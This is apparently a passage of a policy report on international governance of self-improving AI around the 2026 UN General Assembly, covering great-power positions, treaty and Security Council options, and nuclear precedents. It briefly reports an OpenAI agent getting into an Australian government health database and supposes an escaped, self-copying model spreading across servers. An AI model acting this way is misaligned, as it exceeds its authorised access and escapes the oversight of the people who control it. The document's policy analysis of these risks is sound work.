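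The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes this as a call for binding safety measures, but the signatories want to make only testing mandatory. They wrote that AI must remain under human control but did not mention self-improvement or shutdown. If "deployment" means public release, their tests would not cover a model that a company used only for its own research. The proposed institution could treat automated AI research as one of its thresholds, but if that threshold were crossed, it would convene a meeting, not halt the research.

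Three civil-society groups tried to fill these gaps three days later. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they asked governments to limit self-improvement at a common threshold verified by independent experts until it can be done safely. They also called for an international response to AI crises, "including appropriate shutdown mechanisms", and for immediate negotiations. By their count, more than 27 heads of state and government had signed the leaders' call by then.

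### The companies' appeal and the major powers' replies

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* describes the Council's broader debate on AI the year before. France called the 2026 meeting and invited Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the meeting took place amid warnings that AI could soon improve itself and escape human control.

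Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. Both asked governments for safeguards, as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports.

Altman's and Amodei's requests were milder than their warnings. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents. He also said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and with ways for countries to verify what frontier models can do. In these accounts, neither asked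 the Council to limit self-improvement.

The permanent members disagreed about nearly everything.

| Permanent member | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | No pause and no new global governance |
| China | Every country free to choose its AI technology; more open models; no blocs |
| Russia | Each country sets its own controls; talks between governments, by consensus |
| United Kingdom | A single set of global standards, pursued through the G20 in 2027 |
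| France | Joint rules within the UN and a global system of AI governance |

President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would not join a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua by 尚 and 谭 (2026), is the source for Russia's position.

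China sounded more open to cooperation, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, also urged countries to promote open-source models. An international requirement that developers be able to shut down their models would conflict with that policy, because a developer cannot recall weights it has published. China's position leaves room for an agreement on self-improvement if it also covers American companies, but the American position rules out a UN limit for now.

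### How a treaty could start

At a forum in New York that month, ministers and UN officials urged countries to begin negotiations in November on binding rules for autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute, a co-sponsor. Austria has led earlier General Assembly resolutions on such weapons. A treaty on them would restrict what a weapon may do without a person's decision, but it would not affect a laboratory that used AI to design a better chatbot.

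The weapons talks show how the choice of forum can decide the result. Participants wanted to negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so one country can block a text. The General Assembly can avoid this by calling a conference that decides by vote. In 2017, 122 countries at such a conference voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined it.

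An AI treaty made in the same way might be a complete ban that no country with a frontier developer had signed. Such a ban could stigmatise the work but would not slow it.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends a more flexible approach, a general treaty with annexes. The main text would rarely change, and governments would negotiate the details in the annexes. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a similar procedure, which lets a large enough majority tighten the limits on a listed chemical for every member. Compute thresholds need a procedure like that because better software keeps making them obsolete. But the United States and China would have to trust the other members not to outvote them.

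### Whether international law already requires regulation

Governments might not need a new treaty if they already have a legal duty to act. Druzin and his co-authors, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that they do. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Experts generally agree that the risk of human extinction from AI is above zero, though nobody can say by how much.
2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious harm that may be irreversible.
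3. That principle is part of general international law.
4. The right to life obliges governments to protect people from threats, including threats from private companies.
5. Governments therefore have to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The first step is not enough, because many technologies carry a risk above zero. For the argument to work, the risk must be credible as well as possible. Some evidence suggests that it is, including a 2022 survey, cited by Druzin and colleagues, in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war.

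Lawyers disagree about the third step, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact content of the precautionary principle is still disputed. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, which binds countries even without a treaty. The best-known version of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, calls only for cost-effective measures, so a government could argue that a pause costs too much.

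The right to life has a firmer basis, in a 1966 covenant that most countries have joined. But China signed the covenant in 1998 and has never ratified it, and the United States denies that the covenant gives it duties to people outside American territory. Extinction would kill Americans too, so the American objection matters more for smaller, cross-border harms.

An older rule, set out by the International Court of Justice in 1949, may suit those harms better. It says that a country must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another country's rights. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Under that rule, Australia could argue that the United States has to prevent such intrusions. Australia would have to show that American officials knew of the danger, which is another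 reason for developers to report incidents.

Even if every step of the argument holds, it requires governments to take reasonable care and lets them choose how. A country could say that it met this duty by passing a reporting law like the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. The argument therefore supports some regulation of dangerous AI, but no particular cap, waiting period or ban.

A court could not easily enforce the duty either. The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council that accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion, which needs no country's consent. It requested one on climate change in March 2023, and in July 2025 the court answered that countries have to prevent serious climate harm, including by regulating companies. A similar opinion on AI would help people who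 sue or lobby their own governments, but the climate opinion took 28 months, which is a long time in AI development.

### The Baruch Plan and the nuclear agency

The UN began trying to control dangerous technology soon after it was founded. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the US delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect all other nuclear work. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

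The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with the bombs destroyed before the controls were set up. It also refused to give up its veto in an organisation where the United States had many more allies. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the plan was pointless without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

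AI raises the same problem of who goes first. The leading country will want to see inspections working before it stops, and its rival will not want to open its laboratories until the leader has stopped. But the gap is smaller than in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The US lead over China in AI is around seven months by one estimate, so both countries could stop on the same day without either giving up very much.

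The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons have to accept its inspections. The five countries that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons open only the civilian sites they choose to inspectors.

The International Atomic Energy Agency mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. An AI agency modelled on it could inspect data centres in countries such as Norway and Kenya, but it could enter the most important ones only if the American and Chinese governments agreed.

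The agency also depends on others to act on what it finds. Its inspectors report to a board of member governments, which can refer a violation to the Security Council. In 1992 the inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, and in 1993 North Korea refused them a special inspection. The board referred the case to the Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

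Inspections worked in this case, exposing the problem 14 years before the test, but governments then failed to agree on a response. With self-improving AI, they might have months instead of years to agree on one.

### What the Security Council could order

The UN Security Council has legal powers that no AI agency would have. Under the UN Charter, it can declare a threat to the peace and then impose sanctions or authorise force. Such decisions need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. France argues that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to get.

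The Council can make something close to worldwide law. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required every country to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require every country to report any loss of control over an AI and to give an official the power to issue emergency orders to AI developers. It would take effect much sooner than a treaty, because no parliament would have to ratify it. The other 178 UN members could reasonably complain that 15 governments had legislated for them.

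The United States would almost certainly veto a Security Council resolution that limited AI self-improvement, but it might accept one about a particular emergency. If an escaped model were spreading through servers in dozens of countries, no permanent member would gain by protecting it, and the Council could order every government to disconnect the affected servers.

The UN Security Council would have to act quickly. It took five days to agree on sanctions after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, and a model that copies itself could spread widely in that time. Members could shorten the delay by agreeing beforehand on what evidence would trigger a meeting and on a draft order.

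### The case against a global authority

The R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* calls worldwide control of AI by a single regulator unwise and unlikely to work. The institute, an American think tank, argues that bans and pauses are futile because no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries advance. It also warns that reducing one threat to humanity can create another, including war. It prefers constant communication between countries, agreements on malicious uses, and informal norms that professional bodies develop.

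American policy in 2026 fits the first argument well. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise sees the rivalry between the United States and China as one of two main obstacles to the UN's ambitions. The other is that private companies hold most AI capabilities. But R Street's argument applies best to a country that stops alone. Rivals have accepted limits that bound both sides, and R Street itself acknowledges that treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons have helped with some threats.

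The warning about war is a good argument against an authority that could order attacks on data centres, but a much weaker argument against an authority that could only inspect them and publish the results.

A global authority could also impose the same mistake on every country. If it set a threshold too low, no country would be free to show that a higher one was safe. And the government or officials who controlled the authority would decide who may build the most powerful AI. Supporters can reply that a few companies already make that decision. Türk told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI. That is a reason to supervise the companies, but national governments could supervise them too.

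### Smaller coalitions

A group of willing countries could move faster than the whole UN. The signatories of the leaders' call lack frontier laboratories, but they have leverage because they include the Netherlands, and makers of advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A coalition could also work with Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, which a treaty open only to UN members would exclude because Taiwan is not a member.

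A coalition could also make access to its customers depend on inspection. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, a quarter of it in coalition countries, and secret research would give it a head start worth $5 billion. If it refused to admit inspectors, it would lose $10 billion a year, more than the head start is worth. Everyone can see a refusal, so the coalition could respond without having to catch the developer doing secret research. The inspectors would still have to be able to find a violation once they were inside. On 28 September Brakel wrote that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed on-site inspectors the week before.

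The disadvantages are that a coalition cannot enter a laboratory in California or Hangzhou without permission, and that a developer might prefer to give up the customers. Washington might also retaliate with tariffs. Fu warned the Council against "us-vs.-them" groups in technology, and China is building its own body, the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. If two blocs set different thresholds, developers could choose the less strict one.

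Coalitions can also weaken when their members feel threatened. In 1997 a group of countries that included Canada, Norway and Austria completed a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, after consensus talks had failed to produce a ban. Most countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the 2026 call on AI, have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. A government that thought a rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI would have a similar reason to leave an agreement limiting AI.

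The United Kingdom plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, which would bring together a smaller group that still includes the United States and China. The G20 has no inspectors and cannot pass binding rules, but its members could agree on what counts as an AI incident and how quickly to report one. Bengio and Altman both asked for this, and the United States could accept it without submitting to a global authority.
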